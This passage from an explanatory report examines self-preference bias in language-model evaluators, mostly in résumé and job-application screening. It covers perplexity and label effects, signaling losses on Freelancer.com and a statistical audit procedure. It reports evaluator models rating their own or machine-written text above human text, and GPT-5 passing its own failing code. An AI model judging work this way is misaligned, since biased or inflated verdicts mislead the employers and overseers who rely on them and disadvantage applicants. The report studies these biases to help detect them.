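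A strong model's mistakes can be subtle and hard for anyone to spot. To account for this, the researchers compared GPT-5's code with code from similarly capable models, one at a time, and kept only the tests that both models had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code as the other model's.

That result could occur even if the model neither recognizes its own writing nor rewards a style, because it may misread a problem the same way when writing the code and when checking it. This explanation applies less to résumé summaries and advertisements, which have no correct answer.

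More reasoning didn't reliably reduce self-preference. At higher reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate at checking whether texts followed instructions (about 92%, up from 84% by default), but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. Roytburg and colleagues also got inconsistent results when they had evaluators reason step by step before choosing.

### Familiar text

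A model could favor its own writing without recognizing it, simply because the wording is familiar. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, the measure of how surprising a text is to a model that also appeared in the studies of search engines. Take two phrases of four words each. A model gives every word in one phrase a probability of ½. In the other phrase it gives three words a probability of ½ and the last word only 1/32. The perplexities are

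(½ × ½ × ½ × ½)^(−1/4) = 2

(½ × ½ × ½ × 1/32)^(−1/4) = 4.

A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, meaning it is easy to predict, because the model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability. Text by other models with similar training should also be fairly predictable, and human text less so. An evaluator that favors predictable text would therefore prefer machine text in general, and its own slightly more. The product and résumé tests show this pattern.

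Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies by two chatbots without knowing which is which. They first measured self-preference. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other chatbot's.

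Wataoka and colleagues then calculated perplexities for six smaller models. Four of the six favored less surprising replies more strongly than people did. For those four, it made little difference whether the model had written the reply itself. They conclude that self-preference is mostly a preference for familiar text.

GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, is missing from this part of the study because its perplexities weren't available. The six models date from 2023. Newer Llama models also favored predictable replies more than people did, but the dataset contained none of their own replies, so the researchers couldn't check whether authorship mattered. Chatbots wrote every reply, so the study didn't test whether familiarity explains a preference for machine-written text over human writing.

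Later evidence suggests familiarity is at most part of the explanation. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs that were similarly predictable to the evaluator. In the most predictable quarter of outputs, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 for code (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61), compared with 1.03 for answers to medical questions and 0.94 for following instructions. In the search-engine studies, perplexity explained very little of how retrievers ranked documents.

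A model can also reward features of style that have little to do with perplexity. In the cover-letter study, measured features such as closeness to the job advertisement explained the scores about as well as knowing which model wrote the letter.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the evaluated models' wording by having ten current models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated one another's selections. The selections differed enough that a simple program could identify which model had made one 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

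Seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average. But good selectors got high scores from most evaluators, and two models hardly varied their ratings, giving one of two neighboring scores at least 81% of the time for each quality they rated. Without those two models, and after adjusting for the quality of the selections, the average advantage for a model's own selections was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

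Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against familiarity, since a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because familiarity in Wataoka and colleagues' sense concerns wording, and every model chose from the same sentences. Self-recognition may also depend on wording, so under both explanations, self-preference should fade when a model selects sentences but writes none.

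### When the evaluator is told who wrote the text

Labels have large effects even when the text stays the same. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write short blog posts for the same ten titles. The same models then picked the best of the three posts for each title, with no labels, true labels or false labels. The table shows how often Gemini and Claude picked their own posts.

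| Label on the evaluator's own posts | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 47% |
| "Gemini" | 11% | 18% |
| "Claude" | 51% | 60% |

Without labels, both models mildly favored their own posts, giving them more than the third of the votes that an even split would produce. Labeling a post "Gemini" hurt its chances and labeling it "Claude" helped, whichever of the two models was judging. With true labels, Claude therefore seemed to favor its own posts, while Gemini seemed to disfavor its own. Across all conditions, labels shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points but shifted ratings for qualities such as coherence by no more than 12.

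These effects seem to reflect reputation more than self-preference. With one set of false labels, Gemini mostly chose posts labeled "Claude", and Claude mostly chose its own posts, which were labeled "ChatGPT". Saraf and colleagues write that evaluators consistently favored posts they believed were their own under these labels, but their figures don't support this. The study used only 30 posts. The researchers also changed all three labels at once, so a post could also gain votes because a rival had received a less popular name.

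To remove the effect of a model's reputation, Chae and colleagues told the evaluator that a selection was either its own or by "another language model", without naming any model. The label "your own selection" raised the score by 0.43 points on average, regardless of the selection's actual source. All ten models gave higher scores under that label than under the other. Compared with their ratings without labels, six models both raised scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered scores for those labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores under the first label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the second.

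The effect also appeared in the more realistic task of rating research proposals, but it was smaller and less uniform. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.12.

Labels can therefore change a model's judgment in at least two ways, by naming an author with a reputation or by telling the model whether the text is its own. Neither can explain the gaps in the product and résumé tests, where the evaluators saw no labels. An employer could still create a label effect by accident, for example by asking a model to improve an application and then rate it in the same conversation.

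### Three tests that could separate the causes

Each explanation predicts something different when researchers change the wording, the label or the evaluator.

| Explanation | Another model paraphrases the text | Label removed or swapped | Evaluator from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | The evaluator's preference for its own text shrinks | The preference survives without a label, though a false label may override it | The new evaluator favors its own text instead |
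| Familiarity or style | The effect depends on the new wording | No change | The preference remains if both evaluators like the same style |
| Label effect | No change | The preference disappears without a label and follows a false one | The effect depends on how the new evaluator treats the label |

The paraphrasing test has produced the least evidence. Panickssery and colleagues proposed it in 2024 but didn't run it. Taslim Mahbub and Shi Feng later tried replacing words with synonyms and paraphrasing answers to reading questions. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated that setup with their control, two of the three evaluators showed no excess preference for their own answers. That setup is therefore a poor way to test whether paraphrasing removes such a preference.

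In the résumé polishing experiment, the evaluator reworded a human summary and then preferred its own version. This shows that wording matters, but the evaluator could have either recognized its own writing or preferred the style. A better test would have a third model paraphrase both the human and machine summaries. If the evaluator's preference then disappeared, the original wording must have caused it. If the evaluator still chose the summaries that began as machine text, their content would be a more likely reason. None of the hiring or product tests included this comparison.

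Experiments with labels are more conclusive, but only on the narrower question of whether evaluators respond to a claim about authorship. Panickssery and colleagues also swapped the labels on pairs of summaries. In one news collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary falsely labeled as their own. The swap made no clear difference in the other collection, or for Llama 2 in either. Evaluators can evidently respond to such a claim, but these experiments don't test whether they infer authorship from unlabeled text and then act on it.

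For résumés and advertisements, the clearest evidence comes from changing the evaluator, and it supports the explanation that models reward a style rather than recognize their own writing. Evaluators from different developers preferred the same product descriptions, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's résumé summaries to its own. In Pagan and colleagues' study of cover letters, Gemini 3.5 Flash appeared to favor its own model family. When it received only the letters, it ranked its own 2.1 places above the middle and those of Gemini 3 Flash 1.9 places above. But both models were also among the three highest-scoring writers across all nine evaluators, so other evaluators largely shared this preference.

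In Pombal and colleagues' tests on code, however, replacing GPT-5's verdicts with a majority vote of five models from different developers cut its self-preference ratio from 20 to about 4. The same change cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio from 1.8 to 1.3. Adding other developers' models can therefore reduce errors specific to one model, though it would probably do little about a preference for machine prose that the models share. Some self-preference remained after the vote, partly because the models tended to miss the same failures.

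### Why a successful instruction doesn't reveal the cause

Xu and colleagues describe their instruction to ignore a résumé's origin as a remedy that targets self-recognition. But the instruction also asked the model to pay attention to content, and a model that had been rewarding polish could do that without recognizing its own work.

Even if the change came entirely from the words about authorship, its cause would still be unclear. The evaluator may have learned to associate certain phrases with AI in general and marked them down when the prompt mentioned AI. It may also have treated the instruction as a hint to choose more human summaries.

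Testing the same instruction on pairs that match a rival model's summaries against human ones would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the instruction works by suppressing self-recognition, it should reduce the evaluator's preference for its own summaries over human ones and leave its preference for the rival's nearly unchanged. If both preferences fall by about the same amount, the evaluator is probably giving less weight to something that the two models' summaries have in common. A prompt that asks the evaluator to focus on content, without mentioning authorship, would show how much of the reduction comes from that request alone.

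Xu and colleagues tested the instruction only on models comparing their own summaries with human ones, so their results don't show whether it also reduces the advantage of applicants who used a different model.

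## What the preference costs applicants and employers

An evaluator that picks machine-written text nine times in ten in a paired test may do little damage in a real job market, because many employers don't use one, a recruiter may overrule it, and nearly every applicant may already write with AI. Researchers disagree about how large the losses would be and who would bear them. Some of the most striking figures in this debate are about AI making applications less informative to any reader, human or machine, which is a separate problem from the preference for machine-written text.

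### Why a good application used to be informative

Economists call a carefully written application a *signal*, something a candidate does that reveals a quality the employer can't observe directly. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. A signal works only if sending it takes effort or money, and takes more from weaker candidates than from stronger ones. Otherwise everyone would send it, or nobody would.

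Suppose tailoring an application to a job is worth $30 to a freelancer because it improves the chance of getting the work. A skilled programmer understands the job quickly and spends $20 worth of time on the application, while a weaker one would need $40 worth. Only the skilled programmer gains from tailoring, so the employer can treat a tailored application as a sign of skill. If a chatbot cuts the cost to $1 for both, both send tailored applications and the employer can no longer use them to judge skill.

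### Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured this signal in *Making Talk Cheap* using Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and workers reply with a short written proposal and a price. For coding jobs, they had a language model rate how well each proposal was tailored to the job post, and they used click data to see how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

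Before AI writing tools spread, employers paid extra for tailored proposals. Increasing tailoring by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Workers who put more effort into their proposals wrote more tailored ones and were more likely to complete the job. After the tools spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less time to write.

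Galdin and Silbert then built a mathematical model of the market as it was before these tools and simulated what would happen if employers had no written proposals. The table shows the changes. A worker's surplus is their pay minus the costs of doing the job and applying for it, and an employer's surplus is the value of the work minus its price.

| Outcome | Change without written signals |
|---|---|
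| Hiring of workers in the top fifth of ability | −19% |
| Hiring of workers in the bottom fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Hiring rate per posted job | −1.5% |
| Workers' surplus | −4% |
| Employers' surplus | less than +1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

The first two figures are relative changes, so a top worker who used to win 10 jobs in 100 attempts would win about 8. Able workers lose seriously, but the market as a whole loses very little. Employers gain slightly because the lower wages they pay make up for hiring less able people. Able workers tend to have higher costs, so they struggle when they can compete only on price. Their other visible characteristics, such as their reputation on the site, hardly help, because they explain only about 3% of the variation in ability.

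The simulation is an extreme case because it assumes that proposals become useless, whereas a real employer might still learn something from one or ask the worker a question. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), which also studied Freelancer.com, also found that cover letters became less informative, but it found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages had changed. An unchanged matching rate is compatible with the simulation, because a market can fill about as many jobs as before with different people. The simulated 5% fall in wages is harder to reconcile with that paper's result.

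Cui and colleagues suggest that losses could be greater in markets where employers have fewer credible alternative signals. AI could also overwhelm employers with applications in markets with fewer limits on applying.

### When help with writing helps employers too

In a field experiment with more hopeful results, Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton randomly offered some of nearly half a million job seekers on an online labor market an automated tool that suggested improvements to the writing in their résumés. Those who got the offer were 8% more likely to find work, and the researchers found no evidence that their employers were less satisfied with them. The researchers argue that clear writing helps employers see what a candidate can do, even if it isn't itself a sign of ability.

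The experiment took place before ChatGPT, and correcting someone's prose is a smaller intervention than writing the whole application. The two groups also competed for the same jobs, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from hires that other applicants would otherwise have gotten. If the groups were equal in size and the tool created no extra hiring, an 8% gap would mean roughly 4% more hires for one group and 4% fewer for the other.

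In a second experiment, Wiles and Horton offered a random group of employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers posted more jobs, but their posts were less likely to lead to a hire. This looks like the signaling problem in reverse, since a post that takes little effort to write is weaker evidence that the employer is serious.

### Lost signals and biased evaluators

The losses on Freelancer.com arise because strong and weak applicants start to look alike, so they don't measure a preference for machine text. They fall on able workers, including those who use AI, and even a perfectly fair reader couldn't prevent them. A preference for machine text instead hurts people who write without AI, whatever their ability, and an employer could in principle remove it by correcting or replacing the evaluator.

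The two losses also change differently as more people use AI. Once everyone uses it, applications are at their least informative, while a general preference for machine text no longer puts anyone at a disadvantage. To see what happens on the way there, suppose that an employer shortlists a share *s* of applicants, that a share *u* of them use AI, and that the evaluator is *r* times as likely to pick an AI-written application. An applicant who writes without AI then has a chance of

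*s* / (1 + *u*(*r* − 1)).

The table uses invented values of 100 applicants, 20 places and *r* = 2. The last column compares the number of places people without AI get with the number a neutral evaluator would give them.

| Applicants using AI | Chance with AI | Chance without AI | Places lost by those without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 18% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 27% | 13% | 3.3 |
| 90 | 21% | 11% | 0.9 |

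The advantage of using AI fades as it spreads. When 90 of the 100 applicants use it, their chance is barely above the 20% average. But the ten who still write for themselves have only about half the average chance, which is lower than when most people wrote their own. Together they lose less than one place because there are so few of them. A study of the whole market could therefore find almost no harm when the harm to each of them is greatest.

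Some kinds of writing are already close to that point. Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated from word frequencies that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of AI help by the end of 2025. Job applications may be further from it. At the law firm Shoosmiths, around 50% of candidates said they had used AI in their application, up from around 30% a year earlier, according to ISE's *What Shoosmiths can teach us about AI in recruitment*.

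The preference could also fade because the evaluators change. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They call a finding expired when the trend across models leaves a fifth or less of the original effect. A preference for AI-written abstracts had expired, and the trend had reversed direction, but self-preference among models acting as judges had grown stronger.

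If résumé screening has changed in the same way, writing without AI is now less of a disadvantage than it was when GPT-4o was the evaluator, and using the employer's own model matters more. That is a big assumption, since the abstracts result may not carry over to résumés. Queen and Zou also kept each study's original setup, so their self-preference result may share the flaw that Roytburg and colleagues found in earlier tests, where uncertainty on hard questions was counted as favoritism.

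### When competing applicants all rewrite

Pappalardo's simulation shows how much a ranking can change when many applicants tailor their résumés to the same posting. The résumés and postings predated ChatGPT and covered eight occupations. Language models rewrote the résumés up to ten times under four kinds of prompt. When 20 candidates were ranked by how closely their résumés matched the posting, a single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five.

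For comparison, a completely random reshuffle would leave an average of

5 × 5/20 = 1.25

of the original five in place and replace the other 3.75. Replacing more than 2.5 of them means that one rewrite did at least two-thirds as much damage to the top of the ranking as shuffling the pile.

Unsupported claims accounted for nearly all of the better match, and replacing or removing them also made the résumés less alike. Even then, more than a third of the original top five were displaced. An employer that checked every claim would therefore still get a noticeably different shortlist, presumably because rewriting also changes how a résumé presents true facts.

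The score only compares a résumé with the posting, so this isn't favoritism toward machine text. A similarity score also normally gives the same text the same number every time, so this isn't the scoring noise that Pagan and colleagues held responsible for some of the displacement they found.

It is less clear whether employers lose anything. The original top five were the candidates whose résumés best resembled the posting, and nobody checked whether they would have been the best at the job. If the original ranking was poor, reordering it does the employer little harm, though some candidates still lose an interview.

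Several rounds of rewriting are plausible. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) describes a system that scores a résumé against the job description, rewrites it and scores it again. If the score hasn't risen enough, the system repeats the process, up to five times. Each applicant has a reason to use such a tool if rivals do, even if all applicants would be better off without it.

Invented facts can also cause trouble after screening. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) describes tools that rewrite a résumé and then use the result to prepare interview questions and feedback. An invented certificate then becomes the basis of a question in a real interview. When the test résumés left out names and contact details to protect privacy, the fully automated version made some up. An applicant who doesn't read the rewritten résumé carefully may have to explain experience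 they never had, and the employer may waste an interview.

Recruitment companies say that employers already face these problems. Robert Half's *AI-generated CVs* says that CVs increasingly resemble one another and that employers spend more time checking whether the experience listed is genuine. Business Quarter's *Employers question reliability of recruitment screening* (2026) covers a report by the hiring company Willo, in which employers doubted their screening and had more confidence in practical assessments. Robert Half and Willo both sell services to employers with these problems, so they have a reason to stress them, but their account fits the evidence from Freelancer.com.

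### Who writes without AI

In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, 58% of US adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 or older. Use also rose with education, from 18% of people with a high school education or less to about half of college graduates. These figures suggest that a preference for machine-written text would hurt older applicants and those with less schooling more than others, though the survey is old for such a fast-changing technology and many people over 65 aren't looking for work.

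The evidence on disadvantaged groups is less one-sided. ISE reports that at Shoosmiths, a law firm that has openly allowed applicants to use AI since late 2023, those from underrepresented groups were more likely than others to use it. An evaluator that favored machine text would have helped these groups on average, which is the opposite of what the "gate tax" argument predicts. However, the figures depend on candidates admitting they used AI, and law firm applicants aren't typical of people on low incomes.

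People writing in a second language may have the most to gain from AI-assisted writing. Kobak counts the removal of language barriers among its benefits. In the essay-grading research, some models marked down non-native phrasing, which a chatbot can remove before an evaluator reads the text. A non-native speaker who writes without AI could therefore be penalized for both the phrasing and the missing polish.

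The preference could help or hurt disabled applicants. A chatbot may greatly help someone with dyslexia, but a blind applicant can't use it if the website doesn't work with their screen reader. An average for all disabled people would hide this difference.

Some people who could use AI choose not to, and others follow a rule against it. ISE reports that many other firms were banning AI outright when Shoosmiths adopted its policy. If a firm bans AI but screens with an evaluator that prefers machine text, applicants who obey the ban lose places to those who ignore it. The employer then selects for dishonesty, which is probably worse for it than a slightly weaker shortlist.

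### Whether AI writes different résumés for men and women

Using AI may not help everyone equally. In June 2026 Jen Horsburgh described asking Google's Gemini to improve her résumé and then repeating the request under a man's name. Gemini called the volunteer work "community service" in the woman's résumé and "leadership" in the man's. It also wrote that the woman had "assisted with" projects and that the man had "engineered" them.

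*Does AI Give Male Lawyers Better Resumes?* (Patrice, 2026) describes a more careful version of the test. The legal news site Above the Law combined real lawyers' biographies into one fictional record and gave it to Gemini in two new chats, once as "Vivian" and once as "Thomas". This time the two résumés used much the same verbs, but Thomas's opened with a summary that called him "high-performing". It also included his pro bono work, which Vivian's left out.

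One résumé per name is very weak evidence. Chatbots give different answers to the same request, so two résumés for Thomas might have differed just as much. Separating the effect of the name from chance would take many résumés under each name. If the difference is real, an evaluator could favor men even with names hidden, because the writer model would already have given them stronger résumés.

### What recruiters do with AI text

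In many firms a person reads whatever gets past the software, and people, unlike the software, often count AI text against an applicant. In *How to use AI authentically when applying to law firms*, the law firm Foot Anstey tells applicants that recruiters spot AI-generated applications instantly. That is doubtful as a general claim, since recruiters seldom find out when they have guessed wrong. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) cites a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted having turned away real candidates they thought were AI. The figure doesn't show how many candidates each recruiter turned away, so it doesn't measure the risk to an individual applicant.

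Suspicion can also hurt people who write their own applications. Most recruiters no longer believe that candidates write their own CVs, according to a report covered by Cawley (2026) in *A CV used to be a candidate's account of themselves*. A recruiter who assumes that every CV is machine-written gives no extra credit to someone who wrote theirs without help. The field experiments in *Labor market signals* suggest that recruiters value good human letters once they know that applicants use language models, but this only helps if recruiters can tell which letters people wrote themselves.

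Applicants are adapting their CVs to both AI and human readers. Some change their CVs because they expect AI to read them, according to research by the jobs site CV-Library (Jones, 2026, *Jobseekers writing their CVs for robots rather than humans, study suggests*). CV-Library worries that this makes it harder for candidates to stand out. Young job seekers are also rewriting their CVs for fear of sounding like AI, according to *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026).

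An evaluator's bias toward AI-written applications and a recruiter's suspicion of them can cancel out in the interview rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluator passes 40% of AI-written applications and 20% of human-written ones. Of those that pass, the recruiter interviews 20% of the AI-written applications and 40% of the human-written ones. Both groups then have an interview rate of 8%, so the employer sees no bias in those rates. But the evaluator has rejected 80% of the human-written applications before the recruiter, who would have preferred them, could read them.

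### When employers share an evaluator

A biased evaluator does less harm if applicants can go elsewhere. Suppose that someone applies to ten employers and each evaluator rejects half of all applicants. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance of ten rejections is

(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

Suppose ten employers each pass half of the applicants they screen. If all ten use the same evaluator and apply the same standard to the same résumé, half of the applicants pass every screening and the other half pass none. The average applicant still passes five screenings, the same as if the employers had decided independently.

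Using different models may not restore those second chances if the models share a preference for machine-written text. Models from different developers did share it in the product tests, so ten employers with ten different models could still reject many of the same human-written applications. Using different models would help more against self-preference, because each model would favor a different group of applicants.

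Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, published in May 2026, covers 4 million real applications, sent by 3.4 million people to 150 employers that all used a tool from the same vendor. The researchers conclude that such tools shut the same people out of jobs everywhere they apply. The study didn't test whether the tool preferred machine-written text, but it shows that many employers can depend on one vendor's judgment.

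The data contain only about 1.2 applications per person. Since everyone sent at least one, at most about 600,000 people, or 18%, sent two or more. The evidence that rejections repeat across employers must come from this group, which is very large but may differ from the people who applied only once in the data.

The study also shows that an average can hide disparities in individual positions. In some positions, the tool recommended one racial group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group. About 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to a position where their own group faced such a gap. When the researchers pooled all the positions, they found no such gap. A preference for machine-written text could also vary by job, as it did in Xu and colleagues' simulated shortlists, so a vendor's overall figure may be a poor guide to a particular vacancy.

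Estimates of how many employers use AI screening tools vary widely. Stanford HAI puts the share at 90% of US employers, while Hale (2026), in *Over half of firms are still holding off using AI for recruitment*, reports that most firms don't use AI for recruitment yet. Part of the gap may come from what each survey counts as AI, since software that sorts applicants is much older than chatbots. A preference for machine-written text matters only when an employer's software judges the writing itself, and the share of employers with such software is probably smaller than 90%.

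One advantage of a shared evaluator is that the vendor can fix a bias for all its customers at once. But changing the model could also introduce a new bias for all of them on the same day.

### A law firm's experience

Accounts of the preference in actual hiring are rare. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* columnist Pilita Clark wrote that the signs suggest AI screeners do prefer CVs written by AI, and she called one law firm's experience revealing. The Irish Times ran the column as *What if AI prefers CVs written by AI?* (2026).

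A case like this can show that an employer has noticed the problem in practice, which gives other firms a reason to check their own screening, but it can't show how common the problem is. Even a much higher pass rate for AI-written CVs at one firm wouldn't prove bias, because applicants who use AI may be better prepared or better qualified. To test for bias, the firm would need matched pairs of CVs or a human baseline.

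Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, has collected something close to a human baseline. It replaced its long written application form with a virtual interview that produces a transcript. During the trial, staff scored every transcript and the firm compared their scores with the AI's, but it based no decisions on the AI's scores, according to Legal Cheek. If the firm also asked candidates whether they had prepared their answers with AI, it could check whether the software scored those candidates higher than its staff did.

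## How to audit a screening system, and what the law asks

Mishcon de Reya tested its software before relying on it, but most employers worried about a preference for machine-written text already use a screening system. They can still measure the preference, and probably reduce it, but they have to run an experiment because they can't measure it from their hiring records.

### Why hiring records don't reveal the preference

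An employer that suspects bias against women can compare the pass rates of men and women, but it can't check for bias against people who write without AI this way because it doesn't know which applicants they are. Pagan and colleagues point out that demographic bias leaves statistical traces in hiring outcomes, while an employer has to set up a test in advance to see the effect of applicants' writing tools.

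Using an AI detector to sort applicants can make the gap in pass rates look smaller than it is, because detectors make mistakes. Suppose that half of the applicants use AI, and that the evaluator passes 30% of them and 20% of the others. If the detector puts a fifth of each group in the wrong group, the measured pass rates are 28% for the "AI" group and 22% for the "human" group, a gap of 6 points instead of 10. Asking applicants whether they used AI avoids the detector's errors, but some won't admit it, especially if the employer bans AI.

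Even a perfect record of who used AI wouldn't show whether a screening system favors machine-written text, because the applicants who used AI may also be stronger candidates. Matched pairs rule out that explanation because both versions of an application describe the same qualifications.

### How to run the audit

The employer first collects applications written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since few applicants then could have used a language model. Xu and colleagues used public résumés from that period. An employer's own archive is better because the applications match its jobs, but data protection rules may have required it to delete them. Applications for jobs that have changed little since then work best. If no old applications remain, the employer can pay people to write new ones under supervision.

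The auditor then has several models rewrite each application. These should include the evaluator's own model, a popular free chatbot and a model from a third developer, so that the auditor can distinguish self-preference from a general preference for machine text. A professional editor should also rewrite some of the applications without AI. If the evaluator favors the editor's versions as strongly as the machine-written ones, it is favoring polished writing in general.

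Someone has to check that the rewriting added no facts and dropped none. An audit is most likely to go wrong at this step, given how often the models in Pappalardo's tests added unsupported claims. Software can first list the employers, dates, qualifications and numbers in both versions. A person should then read the pairs and repair or discard any that don't match.

The test must use the same prompt, model version and settings as the real system, and the same complete file. An audit of cover letters alone would exaggerate the problem, because the choice of writer model matters much less when the evaluator also has the CV. The wording of the prompt matters too. Hoffmann and colleagues asked Gemini for the probability of hiring a freelancer, which they note may have led it to consider whether the freelancer would accept the job. Even if a vendor refuses to disclose its prompt or model, an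 employer can create a test vacancy and submit both versions of each application through the normal form.

If the system compares candidates side by side, the audit has to run each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. If the system scores one application at a time, the audit should do the same, counting the version with the higher score as the system's choice and a tie as half a choice for each version.

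Repeating every run shows how much the scores vary by chance. Hoffmann and colleagues scored each combination of freelancer and project three times, and the scores differed for only 2.48% of combinations, never by more than one point out of ten. Pagan and colleagues' evaluators were less consistent, with average standard deviations of up to half a point across four runs. Half a point is about four times the 0.12-point advantage that the best writer models had when evaluators could also read the CV. An auditor can detect such a small effect by averaging over thousands of letters, but not from one applicant's score.

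Next, the recruiters who normally read applications should judge the same pairs, with the same files and the same question, without knowing who wrote what. Ten recruiters judging 20 pairs each are better than two judging 100 each, because each person's taste then affects the result less. The employer should decide in advance how to count "no preference" answers and apply the same rule to the evaluator.

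Finally, the employer should report the selection gap and displacement. The selection gap measures how strongly the evaluator prefers machine text, but not how many people lose an interview. To measure displacement, the employer takes a past vacancy with its real applicants and number of interview places, and runs the system on the original files. It then replaces a random half of the files with machine versions, runs the system again and counts the candidates who lost their places. Some candidates would lose their places in any rerun, so the employer also reruns the system on the unchanged files and subtracts the number who drop out. Repeating this with different random halves gives a stable average.

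### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company uses 200 applications from 2021 to audit the system that screens applicants for a customer service job. Four writer models rewrite 50 applications each, and ten recruiters judge 20 pairs each. Before looking at the results, the company decides that the system fails if both of these are true: it favors machine text significantly more than the recruiters do, and more than one interview place in 20 depends on who wrote the application.

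The table shows the choices in the 200 pairs.

| | Recruiter chose machine text | Recruiter chose human text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator chose machine text | 92 | 48 | 140 |
| Evaluator chose human text | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

The evaluator chose the machine text 70% of the time, a selection gap of 40 points. The recruiters chose it 58% of the time, a gap of 16 points. The difference between the two gaps is 24 points.

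Because both judged the same pairs, only the pairs on which they disagreed contribute to this difference. Let *b* be the 48 pairs in which only the evaluator chose the machine text, *c* the 24 in which only the recruiter did, and *n* the total. The difference between the gaps is

2(*b* − *c*) / *n* = 2 × 24 / 200 = 0.24,

and its standard error is

(2 / *n*) √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) = (2 / 200) √(72 − 2.88) ≈ 0.083.

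The 95% confidence interval is 0.24 ± 1.96 × 0.083, or about 8 to 40 points. It excludes zero, so the evaluator favors machine text more than the recruiters do, but the extra preference could be mild or severe. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the formula treats the 200 judgments as independent when they came from only ten recruiters, each with their own taste.

The company then checks for self-preference. The evaluator chose 37 of the 50 texts written by its own model (74%) and 103 of the 150 written by the other three (69%). The difference of 5 percentage points has a confidence interval of roughly −9 to 20, so the company can't tell whether the evaluator favors its own model's writing. The audit does show that switching to a less common model might not help, because the evaluator also favored the other models' text.

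To measure displacement, the company uses its real limit of 20 interviews. An average of one candidate loses a place when it reruns the system on unchanged files, and four do when it replaces a random half of the files with machine versions, a net difference of three places in 20. Some of those three candidates might also have lost their places with a human screener, because the recruiters mildly preferred machine text too.

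The system fails both tests. The company should change it and repeat the audit on new pairs, because a prompt adjusted until the results on these 200 were even might work only for them.

### How many pairs a small gap needs

An audit of this size could easily miss a smaller bias. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *q* / *d*²,

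where *q* is the share of pairs on which the evaluator and the recruiters disagree, and *d* is the difference between their shares of machine choices. In the example, *q* is 72/200 = 0.36. A 5-point difference between the gaps means a 2.5-point difference between the shares, so *d* is 0.025 and

*n* = 7.84 × 0.36 / 0.000625 ≈ 4,500.

If the question is only whether the evaluator's own gap is 5 points rather than zero, the number of pairs needed falls to about 3,100. With 200 pairs, the company had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 24 points or more.

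The evaluator can judge 4,500 pairs quickly, while a recruiter who needs three minutes for each would take 225 hours. Pairs made by having four models rewrite the same résumé aren't independent, because the evaluator may react to something in the original that all four versions share.

A 5-point gap is probably not worth this effort for a single employer, because it makes machine-written text only about 1.1 times as likely as human writing to be chosen from a pair. A vendor whose software screens millions of applicants has more reason to look for a gap that small, and more files to use in the search.

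### What the remedies cost in accuracy

A remedy should narrow the gap without making the system worse at finding good candidates. An employer can check both by running the changed system on pairs of different past applicants for whom it knows which one did better in the job. It only has performance records for people it hired, so it can learn little from this test about those it turned away.

| Remedy | Effect on the preference | Likely cost in accuracy |
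|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore authorship | Smaller gap, but by very different amounts for different models | Probably small |
| Panel of different models | Fewer errors specific to one model; shared tastes remain | Small with strong models, large with weak ones |
| Structured fields in place of prose | Little prose left to reward | Loses anything that doesn't fit a field |
| One style for all applications | Wording becomes similar | Invented or missing facts |
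| Work samples | Application prose matters less | Probably a gain |
| Human review of rejected files | Preference remains, but people can reverse some rejections | A gain, within the time available |

Xu and colleagues narrowed the gap with an instruction and a majority vote, but they didn't measure the effect on accuracy. An instruction is easy to try. A panel of strong models from different developers is a reasonable precaution against self-preference, but it may not improve accuracy, since averaging several models' marks didn't reliably do so in Corsi and colleagues' grading study.

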